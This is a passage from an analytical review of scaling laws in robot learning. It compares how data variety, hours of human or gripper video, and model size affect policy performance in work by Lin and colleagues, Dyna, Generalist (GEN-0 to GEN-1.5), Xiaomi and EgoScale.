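For each task, the collectors recorded 32 objects in one environment, then one object in 32 environments, then 32 environments each with its own object. They recorded 120 demonstrations of each combination. An environment here is a real place with its own lighting, background and clutter. Lin and colleagues then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or environments, using from about four to all 120 demonstrations of each.

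The larger datasets contained the smaller ones, as in Dyna's data ladder. Lin and colleagues trained longer on the larger datasets, from 53,000 steps up to 500,000, so that every policy could finish learning.

Every policy made 40 attempts under conditions absent from its training data: new objects, new environments or both, depending on what the researchers had varied. A tester gave each step of the task 0 to 3 points. For pouring, a bottle mouth outside the mug earned 1 point, one just above the rim earned 2, and one fully inside earned 3. The final score is

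score = total points / (3 × number of steps)

so a perfect attempt scores 1, or 100%. The tests were blind. Testers ran the policies in a shuffled order from identical starting positions, and only then moved the object and began again.

### The fitted laws

Lin and colleagues fitted power laws to the shortfall, which is 1 minus the score. X is the number of objects, environments or pairs of the two:

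| What X counts | Pouring: shortfall | Mouse: shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one environment | 0.825 × X^(−0.703) | 0.826 × X^(−0.697) |
| Environments, with one object | 1.180 × X^(−0.844) | 0.827 × X^(−0.466) |
| Environments, each with its own object | 1.068 × X^(−0.579) | 1.263 × X^(−0.683) |

The last row matters most to anyone sending a robot to a new site, where both the room and the objects will be unfamiliar. Under those two laws, the shortfall halves with about three times as many environments. The shortfall on Dyna's 14 physical tasks has an exponent of only about 0.08, so halving it would take roughly 5,000 times as many hours. This doesn't make Dyna's data worse, because the UMI demonstrations all showed the task the robot was about to attempt, while Dyna's video shows people doing many different things.

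With six points per curve, these fits have somewhat better support than Dyna's four-point ones, but they forecast only moderately well. A power law fitted to the published scores for 1 to 16 environment-object pairs predicts 83% for pouring at 32 pairs and 82% for the mouse task. The robot scored 88% and 92%. Both forecasts were too low, which means the exponent depends on the range measured. Lin and colleagues estimate that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as they had, to reach 99%. They left that prediction for others to test.

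They also fitted power laws to the mean squared error, the measure Dyna uses in its offline tests. For environment-object pairs, the exponent was 0.317 on both tasks, so ten times as many pairs would roughly halve the error. However, they found the measure unreliable. One way of training the pouring policy gave an error of 0.0049 and a score of 72%, while another gave a higher error, 0.0060, but a better score, 90%. They ended up using the error mainly to catch policies with obvious faults.

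### Where repetition stops helping

In the fits above, the number of demonstrations grew along with the number of environments, so the fits alone can't show which of the two helped. The other policies can. This table gives the pouring scores in new environments with new objects, arranged by the approximate total number of demonstrations:

| Environment-object pairs | 120 | 240 | 480 | 960 | 1,920 | 3,840 |
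|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | | | | | |
| 2 | 18% | 16% | | | | |
| 4 | 30% | 59% | 59% | | | |
| 8 | 55% | 69% | 64% | 63% | | |
| 16 | 53% | 64% | 77% | 77% | 76% | |
| 32 | 44% | 58% | 77% | 84% | 92% | 88% |

Each row of the table adds more demonstrations in the same places. With eight pairs, the score stopped improving after 240 demonstrations. Each column keeps the total number of demonstrations the same but spreads them over more places. At 960 demonstrations, going from eight pairs to 32 raised the score from 63% to 84%.

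The left-hand columns show a limit to the benefit of variety. With 120 demonstrations in total, 32 pairs did worse than eight, presumably because each pair had fewer than four demonstrations, too few to learn the movement from. Lin and colleagues consider the results at this size unstable, but the 240 column has the same pattern.

They put that point at about 50 demonstrations per pair. Performance levelled off at roughly 400 demonstrations for eight pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. In another test, they kept 16 environments with four objects in each and increased the total from 64 demonstrations to 6,400. The pouring score reached 78% at 400 and was 73% at 6,400, so sixteen times as much data brought no improvement. Someone who had measured only the total amount of data would have concluded that robot learning had stopped improving, even though adding environments would still have helped.

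Extra objects also mattered less when there were more environments. With one environment, going from one object to four raised the pouring score from 14% to 36%. With 16 environments, the same increase moved the score from 74% to 73%. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in as many environments as possible, with one new object in each.

### Two new tasks in one afternoon

To check this recipe, four people spent an afternoon recording demonstrations of two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. They recorded 50 demonstrations for each of 32 environment-object pairs, or 1,600 per task. The robot then attempted each task 40 times across eight new environments, with two new objects in each. It succeeded in 87.5% of attempts with the towel and 90% with the charger.

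These are impressive results for perhaps 20 hours of human work. Success with the towel fell to 60% in two of the eight places, but that is only three successes in five trials in each place. The experiment confirms that the recipe works on other simple tasks, but it doesn't test the power law, because Lin and colleagues did not train towel or charger policies on fewer environments.

The policies also relied on a vision network, DINOv2, that had already been trained on a very large collection of images. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the pouring demonstrations, the score fell from 90% to 3%. Learning from demonstrations in only 32 places therefore depended on the variety of images in the earlier training. Dyna uses human video to provide that variety.

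### When hours can stand in for variety

A law stated in hours can still be right if new hours reliably bring new places. Suppose the error depends on the number of places S, and S itself grows as a power of the hours D:

error = a × S^(−b) and S = c × D^g

Substituting one into the other gives

error = a × c^(−b) × D^(−b × g)

The exponent in hours is b × g. If ten times the hours bring ten times the places, g is 1 and the exponent equals b. If all the new footage comes from the old places, g is 0 and the curve is flat. If g is 0.5, ten times the hours bring about three times the places, and the exponent is half of b. The same b can therefore produce a steep or a shallow curve in hours, depending on how the company collects its video.

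*Open-HumanWAM* tested this with two series of human video datasets, each ranging from 100 to 5,000 hours. In the first, tasks and scenes increased with the hours, from 62 to 2,288 tasks and from 222 to 2,953 scenes. In the second, even the 100-hour dataset covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. The researchers gave models trained on these datasets identical post-training and tested them on simulated robots. In unfamiliar scenes, the gain from each tenfold increase in hours was 4.7 percentage points larger when the number of tasks and scenes grew too.

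Both series end with the same 5,000-hour dataset, so the steeper line should start lower. If the two lines meet at 5,000 hours, the more varied 100-hour dataset was about 8 points ahead of the less varied one. A developer who can collect only 100 hours would evidently do better to spread them widely. The number of scenes grew by a factor of 13 while the hours grew by a factor of 50, which corresponds to a g of about 0.66.

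Robot data suggests the same. In *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which the robot model π0.5 generally did better in unseen homes as its training data covered more locations, from 3 to 104, with the number of samples fixed. They work for Hub Labs, which released a video dataset built for variety, but they also cite a contrary result. Long and colleagues added human video to a robot model's training and found no consistent benefit from more varied scenes, objects or interactions when they held the number of clips at 200,000.

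*Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding hours of the same 500 tasks improved generalization more than adding tasks at a constant number of hours per task. On the generalization tasks of RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, going from 1,000 to 4,000 hours of the same tasks raised the score from 5.0 to 7.8. Going from 500 to 6,000 tasks raised it only to 7.0, even though this took 12,000 hours, and performance on precision tasks got worse.

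This is a real objection to collecting rare tasks for their own sake. It is a weaker objection to collecting data in new places, because Sun and colleagues fixed the list of tasks but not the rooms or the people. An extra thousand hours of washing up may well contain hundreds of new sinks. The scores are also so low that nobody should set a budget based on differences of a point or two. Still, "variety" covers several things, and a robot may benefit from more kitchens without benefiting from more kinds of work. Counting hours also ignores the quality of the data, which the developers of GEN-0 examined too.

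### What Dyna's fixed proportions control

According to gmagazine, each source's share of the data is fixed, but this doesn't ensure that the number of places grows in proportion to the hours, because one source may have filmed thousands of kitchens and workshops.

Suppose, for illustration, that the million hours came from 20,000 places, with 50 hours from each. The next table shows roughly how many places each rung would contain under three ways of choosing the footage. All three are compatible with fixed proportions and nested datasets.

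| Hours | Random five-minute clips | Random two-hour sessions | All the footage from randomly chosen places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 490 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 19,950 | 4,400 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 18,600 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

If the smaller datasets were random clips from the full set, the 10,000-hour dataset would already include nearly every place, and the remaining 990,000 hours would only show more of the same places. Dyna's exponent would then mostly measure the value of repetition, and a company might do much better by filming new people. If the smaller datasets were instead made up of whole places, variety and hours would grow together at every size, and the exponent would measure the combined effect of both.

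Real collections do run short of new people in this way. HubEgo-100K has 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 contributors. When Amirian and colleagues put its recordings in random order, the last tenth of the hours added only 356 contributors, or 3% of the total.

In the session column, the number of places hardly grows over the last 900,000 hours, which would help explain why Dyna's robots gained so little from them. This explanation fits the smaller datasets badly, because the number of places increases ninefold between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, while the error on unseen robots fell by just 3%.

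Dyna could settle part of this by publishing the number of places, people and tasks at each dataset size. A direct test would keep the hours fixed and change the variety. *EgoVerse* (2026) did this on a small scale, for example by dividing two hours of footage from a single scene among one to 16 people. It found that both scenes and people matter, and that their relative importance depends on the task. Dyna could train two models on 10,000 hours each, one with 50 hours from each of 200 places and the other with half an hour from each of 20,000. If both predicted robots equally well, hours would be a sensible unit for the law. If the second did much better, the value of Dyna's next nine million hours would depend largely on how many different places they came from.

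## GEN-0: a scaling law from 270,000 hours of manipulation data

Lin and colleagues trained each of their policies on a single task. Generalist AI, a company in San Mateo, California, looked for a scaling law in a model that learns many tasks at once. It pretrained the model, GEN-0, on 270,000 hours of manipulation recorded in homes, warehouses and workplaces. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the error after post-training fell as a power law of the amount of pretraining data. The report came nine months before DYNA-2 and is the main earlier claim of a scaling law at large scale.

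### Who recorded the 270,000 hours

In the 2025 announcement, Generalist wrote of its "robot data operations" and of thousands of "data collection devices and robots", which sounds like a mixture of robot and human recordings. Five months later, when it announced the next model, GEN-1, Generalist was much more definite. It said that it had trained the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, using recordings from low-cost devices that people wear while they work. (A base model is the model as it stands after pretraining.)

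If that is right, robots contributed none of the 270,000 hours, and Generalist presumably used the robots in its earlier announcement for post-training and testing. The statement rests on the company's word. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) repeated it as Generalist's account and added no evidence. Generalist's *towards machines with a thousand hands* doesn't clarify the matter, since it still describes the same collection as an "in-house robotics dataset".

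The devices are wearable pincers that record small movements and camera images, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. They are close relatives of UMI, the hand-held gripper that Lin and colleagues used. Recordings of this kind belong in a category between robot data and ordinary human video:

| | Teleoperated robot | Handheld or worn gripper | Bare hands on video |
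|---|---|---|---|
| What touches the object | Robot gripper | Gripper moved by a person | Human fingers |
| Source of the action labels | The robot's sensors | Tracking of the device | Software that estimates hand joints from images |
| Equipment for each person | A whole robot | A pair of grippers | A headset |

A person with pincers moves at a natural speed and feels the object push back. Generalist contrasts this with teleoperation, which produces slower and less fluid movements. The recording also shows the object between two jaws, much as a robot's own camera would, so a model has to adapt less to control a robot. But the person has to do the job with pincers on both hands. Few cooks would do that for an eight-hour shift, though they could film an ordinary shift with a headset.

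The devices have still let Generalist collect data quickly. In November 2025 it had 270,000 hours and was adding more than 10,000 a week. At that rate, it would reach 500,000 hours in 23 weeks and one million a year later. The company reported reaching 500,000 at about the projected time.

### The law and its missing exponent

To find the law, Generalist pretrained models on subsets of the data of different sizes, then post-trained each model on 16 sets of tasks at the same time. Some tasks, such as building with Lego, test dexterity. Others, such as packing fast food, come from industry, and a few test whether the model can apply a skill to any object it is given. Generalist then measured how well each model predicted the next action in recordings kept out of training. More pretraining data reduced the error on all 16 sets of tasks.

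The fitted law is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error after post-training and D is the number of action trajectories (recorded sequences of movement) in pretraining. This is the same power law as error = a × D^(−b), with α in place of b and D_c^α in place of a. The constant D_c is the amount of data at which the error would be exactly 1.

Counting trajectories instead of hours changes the law's constant but not its exponent. If an average trajectory lasts k hours, D trajectories last H = k × D hours, and the law becomes (k × D_c / H)^α. Generalist's α would therefore be directly comparable with the exponents that Dyna published, but the announcement gives neither α nor D_c, nor any measure of how well the curve fits. Without α, readers can't tell whether ten times more data would reduce the error by 5% or by 50%.

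Generalist uses the law to forecast the error of a model pretrained on a billion trajectories, for a set of tasks in which a robot sorts, unscrambles, buttons and hangs clothes. If each trajectory lasted ten seconds (an invented figure), that would be 2.8 million hours, about ten times what GEN-0 had. The company also uses the law to estimate how much less task data it would need if it did more pretraining. Dyna's tests could not show this tradeoff because they kept the robot data fixed.

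GEN-0's law has one advantage over Dyna's, which was fitted before post-training. Generalist fitted its law after post-training, so it measures only the benefit of pretraining that remains once the model has trained on task data. The company also made sure that the pretraining and post-training recordings came from different people in entirely different environments, so a larger pretraining set could not help by including more footage of the test rooms.

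The announcement leaves open whether robots or people with pincers recorded the 16 task sets. If people recorded them, the law describes how well a model predicts what people do, and only the physical tests provide evidence about robots.

### Blind tests on robots

Generalist ran these tests as blind A/B evaluations, which compare models directly. In one set, it gave models with different amounts of pretraining the same 5.6 hours of task data, and average success rose with the amount of pretraining. Dyna used a similar amount of task data, so this is the part of Generalist's work that most resembles Dyna's physical tests. Generalist plots the success rates with their standard errors but fits no formula to them, so its evidence from robots, like Dyna's, shows only a trend.

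The 5.6 hours were 1% of the available task data. The best results, up to 99% success in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining set with all of the task data, more than 550 hours. One person recording eight hours a day would need about 14 working weeks to produce that much. A 99% success rate is a good result for a factory with one job to automate, but it is weak evidence of what pretraining contributes, because 550 hours of task data may be enough to teach a robot a single job with almost no pretraining.

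### Models too small for their data

The announcement's most original finding concerns model size. Generalist trained versions of GEN-0 with one, six and seven billion parameters and tested them on a long task they had not been trained on. The smallest model soon stopped improving, even with more training. The six-billion-parameter model kept improving, and the seven-billion-parameter model did better still.

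Generalist compares this to ossification, a term from language model research for a network whose parameters have become so fixed that new data no longer improves it. Earlier researchers had seen it in language models with around ten million parameters, a hundredth the size of the smallest GEN-0. The company suggests that physical skill needs a larger network than language does before extra data helps.

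The chart behind this finding has training computation on its horizontal axis. Training a model with one billion parameters takes about a seventh as much computation per hour of data as training one with seven billion, so at equal computation the small model has processed about seven times as much data, and in that sense it was overloaded. Generalist also describes the difference as a phase transition, a sudden change at some critical size, but it reports no model between one and six billion parameters, so the change could be sudden or gradual.

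A gradual version follows from the earlier formula, which has separate terms for model size and data. In this invented example, the error comes only from those two terms. The size term is 0.100 for a small model and 0.020 for a large one. The data term is the same for both models, starting at 0.100 and falling with an exponent of 0.30 as data grows.

| Hours | Error of the small model | Error of the large model |
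|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| 100,000 | 0.150 | 0.070 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 0.045 |

The last 900,000 hours reduce both models' errors by the same 0.025, which is a 36% improvement for the large model and 17% for the small one. A company with only the small model would conclude that more data was losing its value, even though a larger model would have made much better use of it.

So a scaling law for data holds only if the model is large enough for the amounts of data in question. Dyna does not appear to have tested this. topicqueue describes Dyna's experiment as one model trained with four data budgets, and neither the press release nor the newsletter mentions a second model size. The weak results with the largest datasets may mean that the additional video contained little new information, or that DYNA-2 was too small to learn from it. Dyna could find out by training a model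 two or three times as large on the two biggest datasets. If the larger model's error on unseen robots fell by 15% or 20% between those datasets, instead of 6%, the fitted exponent would understate the value of the video.

### Which recordings help most

Generalist concluded from other experiments that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume. The supporting figures it published come from models pretrained on eight different datasets, which outside partners helped collect. Some contained demonstrations of specific tasks, some showed people doing whatever they liked, and the rest fell in between. Generalist post-trained each model on ten sets of long tasks, grouped under dexterity, practical applications and generalization.

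The best and worst datasets in every group differed by less than 5% in mean squared error, so choosing a different supplier has a modest effect on this measure. Because the comparison doesn't list hours of data, it can't show that quality matters more than volume.

The company also used a second measure, reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence (reverse KL), for which it draws several movements from the model for the same moment:

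score = average of [log q(m) − log p(m)]

Here m is one of the model's movements, p is high close to the recorded movement, and q is high where many of the model's movements lie. A lower score is better, and the score falls as the movements get closer to the recording or differ more from one another. This partly corrects the fault in mean squared error that the vase example showed.

The two measures can rank the same dataset very differently. One dataset, a mixture of two kinds of recordings from the same partner, gave the highest prediction error in two of the three groups of tasks and the lowest reverse KL in two. According to Generalist, models that score low on both measures respond best to ordinary post-training on demonstrations. It says a high error with a low reverse KL tends to mean more varied movements, which can help a robot that later learns by trial and error. A scaling law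 in mean squared error, such as Generalist's or Dyna's, may therefore rank datasets in the wrong order for some uses.

### GEN-1 and the jump to 99%

Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026, with more than half a million hours of pretraining data. It reported an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. Each result took about one hour of robot data. The announcement breaks the scores down for three tasks:

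| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Mean | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The means match the published averages exactly, so those averages almost certainly come from these three tasks alone. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 falls short of 99% on some other tasks.

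The increase from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because it compares GEN-0 with the same model trained from scratch. Dyna published no such baseline for its own robots. The gain from pretraining ranges from 20 points for phones to 68 for boxes.

More data alone can't account for the increase from 64% to 99%. The shortfall fell from 36% to 1% while the data grew by a factor of about 1.9. If data alone explained this, the exponent would be nearly 6, and none of the exponents Lin and colleagues found for success on robots exceeded 0.85. Generalist lists several other changes, including more computing power, better pretraining methods, learning from the robot's own experience, human guidance and new ways of running the model.

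Generalist shows runs of 200 boxes, more than 200 vacuums, more than 100 phones and 1,800 blocks without a failure. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would complete 200 attempts in a row about 13% of the time, so the box and vacuum runs fit the stated rate if the company filmed a few runs and chose the best. At that rate, a run of 1,800 blocks would happen about once in 70 million tries, so the robot must be considerably more reliable on that task.

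GEN-1 was an ideal chance to test GEN-0's scaling law. Generalist had the formula and nearly twice as much data, so it could have published the error the law predicted alongside the error it measured. The GEN-1 announcement doesn't include that comparison or a new scaling curve.

GEN-1 strengthens the case that a robot model can learn mostly from data recorded with worn devices. According to Generalist's *beyond world models* (2026), the company trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, without starting from an existing model of images or text. GEN-1's ability to handle objects therefore comes overwhelmingly from the company's own recordings. DYNA-2, by contrast, began as a video generator trained on other footage.

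GEN-1.5, the latest model in the line, appeared in August 2026, the same month as DYNA-2. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports more than eight months of continuous pretraining, during which the error in predicting the next action kept falling. The company sees no sign of the curve leveling off. But the curve plots error over training time, and Generalist added data and changed the architecture and training methods along the way, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

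GEN-1.5 can perform tasks with remarkably little task data. Shown a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, it succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten short tasks such as unzipping a pouch. After ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations per task, it reached 83%. A person can give the demonstrations with handheld grippers or, in some cases, with bare hands in view of the robot's cameras. If pretraining continues to reduce the need for task data, success after a fixed number of hours of post-training may become the wrong measure, because all the models will be close to 100%.

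### Xiaomi's 20,000-hour test

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, reports the numbers that Generalist left out. It describes a vision-language-action model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from UMI grippers. Computing costs limited the scaling experiments to about 20,000 of those hours.

The researchers pretrained a model with five billion parameters on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and all of the 20,000 hours. The error on held-out recordings was lower with more data. With the two smaller datasets, it fell at first and then rose as the model overfitted, so the researchers stopped those runs early. This is a warning about Dyna's ladder, because a model of this size overfitted even with about 5,000 hours of recordings, five times as much as Dyna's lowest rung. (DYNA-2 also learns to predict video, which seems to protect it to some extent.)

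The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, mostly on robot demonstrations, and tested them on physical robots. The tasks were storing shoes, packing bags, organizing tables and tidying sofas. The post-training included these tasks, but the rooms and objects in the test were new. The last column below shows a power law fitted to the shortfall at the first and last of the three pretraining amounts.

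| Hours of pretraining | Success rate | Shortfall | Fitted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 74% | |
| 2,500 | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 25% | 25% |

The researchers did not fit a formula, but a power law with an exponent of about 0.30 passes almost exactly through all three points. At that rate, ten times as much data halves the shortfall, and the success rate with 100,000 hours would be about 85%. The final model was trained on that much data, so the researchers could test the forecast by giving it the same post-training as the others.

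The fit is this close partly by luck, because success rates on physical robots are not measured this precisely. The scores for storing shoes are 0%, 58%, 75% and 92%, all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about 12 attempts per model on that task.

The exponent is nearly four times the 0.08 or so for Dyna's 14 tasks. An hour with grippers may well be worth far more than an hour with bare hands, but the gap in exponents doesn't establish this, because the experiments differ in other ways that favor Xiaomi. Its full post-training collection holds about 10,000 hours, including more than 7,200 from its own robots, and even the part it used for these tests covered many homes. Dyna's robots had at most ten hours per task. Dyna's data series also starts lower and continues to fifty times as many hours. A proper comparison of the two kinds of recording would require pretraining the same model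 on equal hours of each.

Xiaomi also varied the size of the model, training each version on all 20,000 hours. Models with about 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of attempts. The smallest model still succeeded in most attempts, so any threshold like the one Generalist describes either lies below 2.6 billion parameters or takes more than 20,000 hours of data to appear at that size. The researchers varied the amount of data only for the middle model, so they cannot say whether the smallest would have stopped improving sooner.

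They concluded that data is the main bottleneck because the prediction errors depended more on data than on model size. The results on robots are less clear. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 points, while doubling the model from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters added 14. The next doubling of the model added only 4. A developer who looked only at the offline prediction errors would probably have chosen too small a model.

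Xiaomi has released the model's weights, post-training code and scripts for simulated benchmarks under an open license, topicqueue reports, so outsiders can check at least some of this work. Generalist released nothing comparable with its announcement.

### Two claims to be first

Lin and colleagues published power laws for robot policies, with their exponents, a year before GEN-0. Generalist's claim was therefore too broad when it wrote, in announcing GEN-1, that GEN-0 had shown "for the first time" that scaling laws exist in robotics. Generalist can reasonably claim the first such law for pretraining a general robot model on hundreds of thousands of hours of manipulation data.

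Dyna Robotics claimed the "first human-to-robot scaling law" in August 2026. Generalist says that people recorded all of GEN-0's pretraining data and that more of it made robots more successful in blind tests. Like Lin and colleagues' demonstrations, GEN-0 came earlier, so Dyna can claim to be first only with video of bare hands.

The narrower claim would still be substantial, because a person using a gripper has already worked out how to do the job with two jaws, which solves much of the embodiment problem before training begins. But EgoScale had already found a scaling law using bare-handed video.

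## EgoScale: an earlier scaling law from human video

EgoScale came out on 19 February 2026, almost six months before DYNA-2. In it, researchers from NVIDIA, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Maryland pretrained a robot model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) reported that the model's error in predicting people's hand movements fell in a very regular pattern as the researchers added video. After post-training, the models pretrained on more video also did better on a physical robot.

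Most of the video shows people at work in homes, stores, repair shops and factories, doing things like folding clothes, cleaning shoes, potting plants and sanding wood. It covers 9,869 scenes, about one for every two hours of footage.

### From a human hand to a robot's joints

As with DYNA-2, the action labels come from software that tracks hands in the images, so they contain errors. Zheng and colleagues added 829 hours from EgoDex, a public dataset recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks hands more accurately.

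The labels describe the wrist and the fingers separately. For the wrist, the software estimates where the camera is in the room and where the wrist is relative to the camera. Together these give the wrist's pose in the room, W. The label for moment t in an action chunk is

ΔW(t) = W(0)^(−1) × W(t)

which is the wrist's pose at that moment as seen from its own starting pose. A robot can use labels of the same form, because they don't depend on where its arm starts or where its camera is.

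The software tracks the fingers by finding 21 points on each hand. A second program then searches for the 22 joint angles that would put a robot hand, the Sharpa Wave, into the most similar posture without bending any joint past its limit. Roboticists call this retargeting. The program starts each search from the previous frame's angles and smooths the result, which keeps the robot's fingers from jittering.

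Dyna's labels reduce all of this to a grasp signal. Zheng and colleagues tested a model pretrained on even less, wrist motion alone, and it did badly on every task. The robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Labels that recorded fingertip positions worked better on some tasks, but small errors in them could produce impossible finger postures. The 22 joint angles gave the most consistent results. Dyna may therefore have discarded information that its robots with fingers needed, though video prediction could have recovered some of it. Robots with grippers need much less of this information.

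EgoScale's model is a vision-language-action model. It predicts movements by flow matching, as DYNA-2 does, but it doesn't predict video.

### The middle stage

The full EgoScale recipe has an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. For each of 344 tabletop tasks, the researchers recorded about 30 demonstrations by people and five by a robot, totaling roughly 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. The people wore motion-capture gloves and wrist trackers, and their cameras were in the same positions as the robot's. The model could then learn how a familiar human movement looks and feels when the robot performs it.

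This stage lets the robot learn a new task from very little robot data. With one robot demonstration and 100 matched human demonstrations, the model scored 0.88 at folding a shirt. At unscrewing water bottles it scored 0.55, with the same amount of data for each of three bottles. Models that had skipped either the human video or the middle stage failed. (Zheng and colleagues call these scores success rates, but their scoring rules for the two tasks give partial credit.)

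For the scaling test, the researchers skipped the middle stage and went straight from human video to post-training on each task, so the 4 hours of robot data can't explain any of the trend. Dyna's physical tests have the same design in this respect.

### Five amounts of video

Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They tested each model on 2,000 human recordings kept out of training, at 20 random moments per recording. At each moment the model generated 16 possible movements, and the researchers averaged these before computing the mean squared error.

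In the earlier vase example, the average of 16 guesses by the good model lies close to the middle, so its error drops from 2 to about 1.06, almost the same as the bad model's. Averaging therefore removes the penalty for predicting both routes, but the error is then measured on a movement that no robot should make.

The models trained on 1,000 and 2,000 hours of video improved at first, then levelled off or got worse because they were overfitting. The researchers therefore compared the lowest error each model reached, so that later overfitting would not distort the results for the small datasets.

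The five results lie almost perfectly on the curve

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

with an R² of 0.9983. L is the error and ln is the natural logarithm.

Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but this must be a slip. At 4,000 hours the formula would then give −0.0009, and a squared error can't be negative. Rounding can't explain the negative value, because even the most favourable coefficients that round to the published ones give a negative error at 20,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D counts thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, a drop of 37%.

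This is much better evidence for a law than Dyna's four points. If video had no effect, noise alone would produce a fit this close about 0.003% of the time, compared with 4% to 6% for Dyna's fits. The slope is also fairly certain, to within about 8% either way before rounding. A line fitted to the four smaller datasets would have predicted the error at 20,000 hours to within about 3%. Dyna's law, fitted the same way, was off by 8% when predicting the robot error at a million hours.

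The points scatter around the line by only about 1%. Five single training runs would be unlikely to line up this closely if chance often changed a run's error by 5% or 10%. This makes bad luck a slightly less likely explanation for the poor robot score of Dyna's 10,000-hour model, although predictions on unfamiliar robots may well vary more between runs than predictions on people.

### Log-linear laws and power laws

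EgoScale's formula is log-linear, like the one *HumanScale* fitted to prediction error. Each tenfold increase in video lowers the error by a fixed amount, 0.003 × 2.303, or 0.0069, whereas a power law would lower it by a fixed percentage.

The power law in this table, 0.0243 × D^(−0.156) with D in thousands of hours, is a fit to the five values computed from EgoScale's formula.

| Hours | Log-linear law | Power law |
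|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0240 | 0.0243 |
| 2,000 | 0.0219 | 0.0218 |
| 4,000 | 0.0198 | 0.0196 |
| 10,000 | 0.0171 | 0.0170 |
| 20,000 | 0.0150 | 0.0152 |
| 100,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0118 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0083 |
| 10,000,000 | −0.0036 | 0.0058 |

The curves differ by at most 0.0003 up to 20,000 hours, but at a million hours the power law gives an error two and a half times as large as the other curve does.

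The log-linear law is the more optimistic of the two. It subtracts the same amount from the error with each tenfold increase in data, so the percentage reduction grows, from 29% between 1,000 and 10,000 hours to 40% for the next tenfold increase and 68% for the one after that. Nothing in the data suggests that learning speeds up like this. The formula reaches zero error at about three million hours, though rounding in its coefficients means the figure could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 18 million, and the line must bend before then. Zheng and colleagues wisely don't extrapolate beyond their data.

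They do write that there is "no evidence of diminishing returns", but this is true only per doubling, not per hour.

*Open-HumanWAM* fitted a log-linear law to the success rate of simulated robots. In one of its tests, the rate rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of video to 80.0% with 10,000 hours, or about 4.4 points per tenfold increase. If that trend continued, reaching 100% would take hundreds of millions of hours.

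Dyna's error on human video fell by 8% between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, compared with 29% under EgoScale's formula. Part of the gap may come from how error was measured, because averaging 16 predictions removes most of the random spread between them. That spread would otherwise add to the error at every amount of video and make the percentage drop smaller. The models, labels and footage also differ. Still, Dyna's result is a reason for caution about extending EgoScale's line to a million hours, because Dyna went that far and its error fell by only 2% and 4% in the last two steps.

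### Five tasks for a robot with fingers

The physical tests used a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled humanoid with two arms, and a pair of the 22-joint hands. The base and torso stayed still. Zheng and colleagues chose five tasks that need skilful fingers:

- rolling up a T-shirt and putting it in a basket
- separating one card from a deck and sorting it by colour
- picking up fruit with tongs
- unscrewing bottle caps
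- moving liquid from one tube to another with a syringe

Each model learned a task from 100 teleoperated demonstrations, or 20 for the T-shirt.

The researchers trained each policy twice, starting from different random numbers. They probably repeated only the later training on robot data, since pretraining took 256 data-centre chips. Each trained version then made ten attempts at each task, except the bottle task, where it made 16, four with each of four bottles. (An appendix gives 12 for the bottles, which doesn't match four times four.) If the scaling test followed the same plan, each amount of video was tested with 112 attempts, not far from the 140 or so that Dyna probably made for each of its models. Before every attempt, the evaluator lined up the objects with an image of the correct starting scene, which makes the attempts more alike but doesn't hide from the evaluator which model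 is running.

Average task completion rose with each increase in human video, from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000 hours. With 112 attempts, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of at most about ±0.13, so chance variation between attempts can't explain a rise of 0.41.

The completion score gives generous partial credit. A robot that grasps a bottle and turns the cap three times scores 0.6 even if the cap never comes off, and one that lifts several cards in a clumsy bunch scores 0.3. A robot can therefore average 0.30 without finishing any task.

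The score still rises steeply, by about 32 points per tenfold increase in video, compared with 11.6 for Dyna's 14 tasks. A straight line through EgoScale's first and last scores would reach 100% at about 166,000 hours, so this trend has to flatten much sooner than the one for prediction error. The exponent for the shortfall from a perfect score, the measure used in the earlier sections, is about 0.29, compared with about 0.08 for Dyna.

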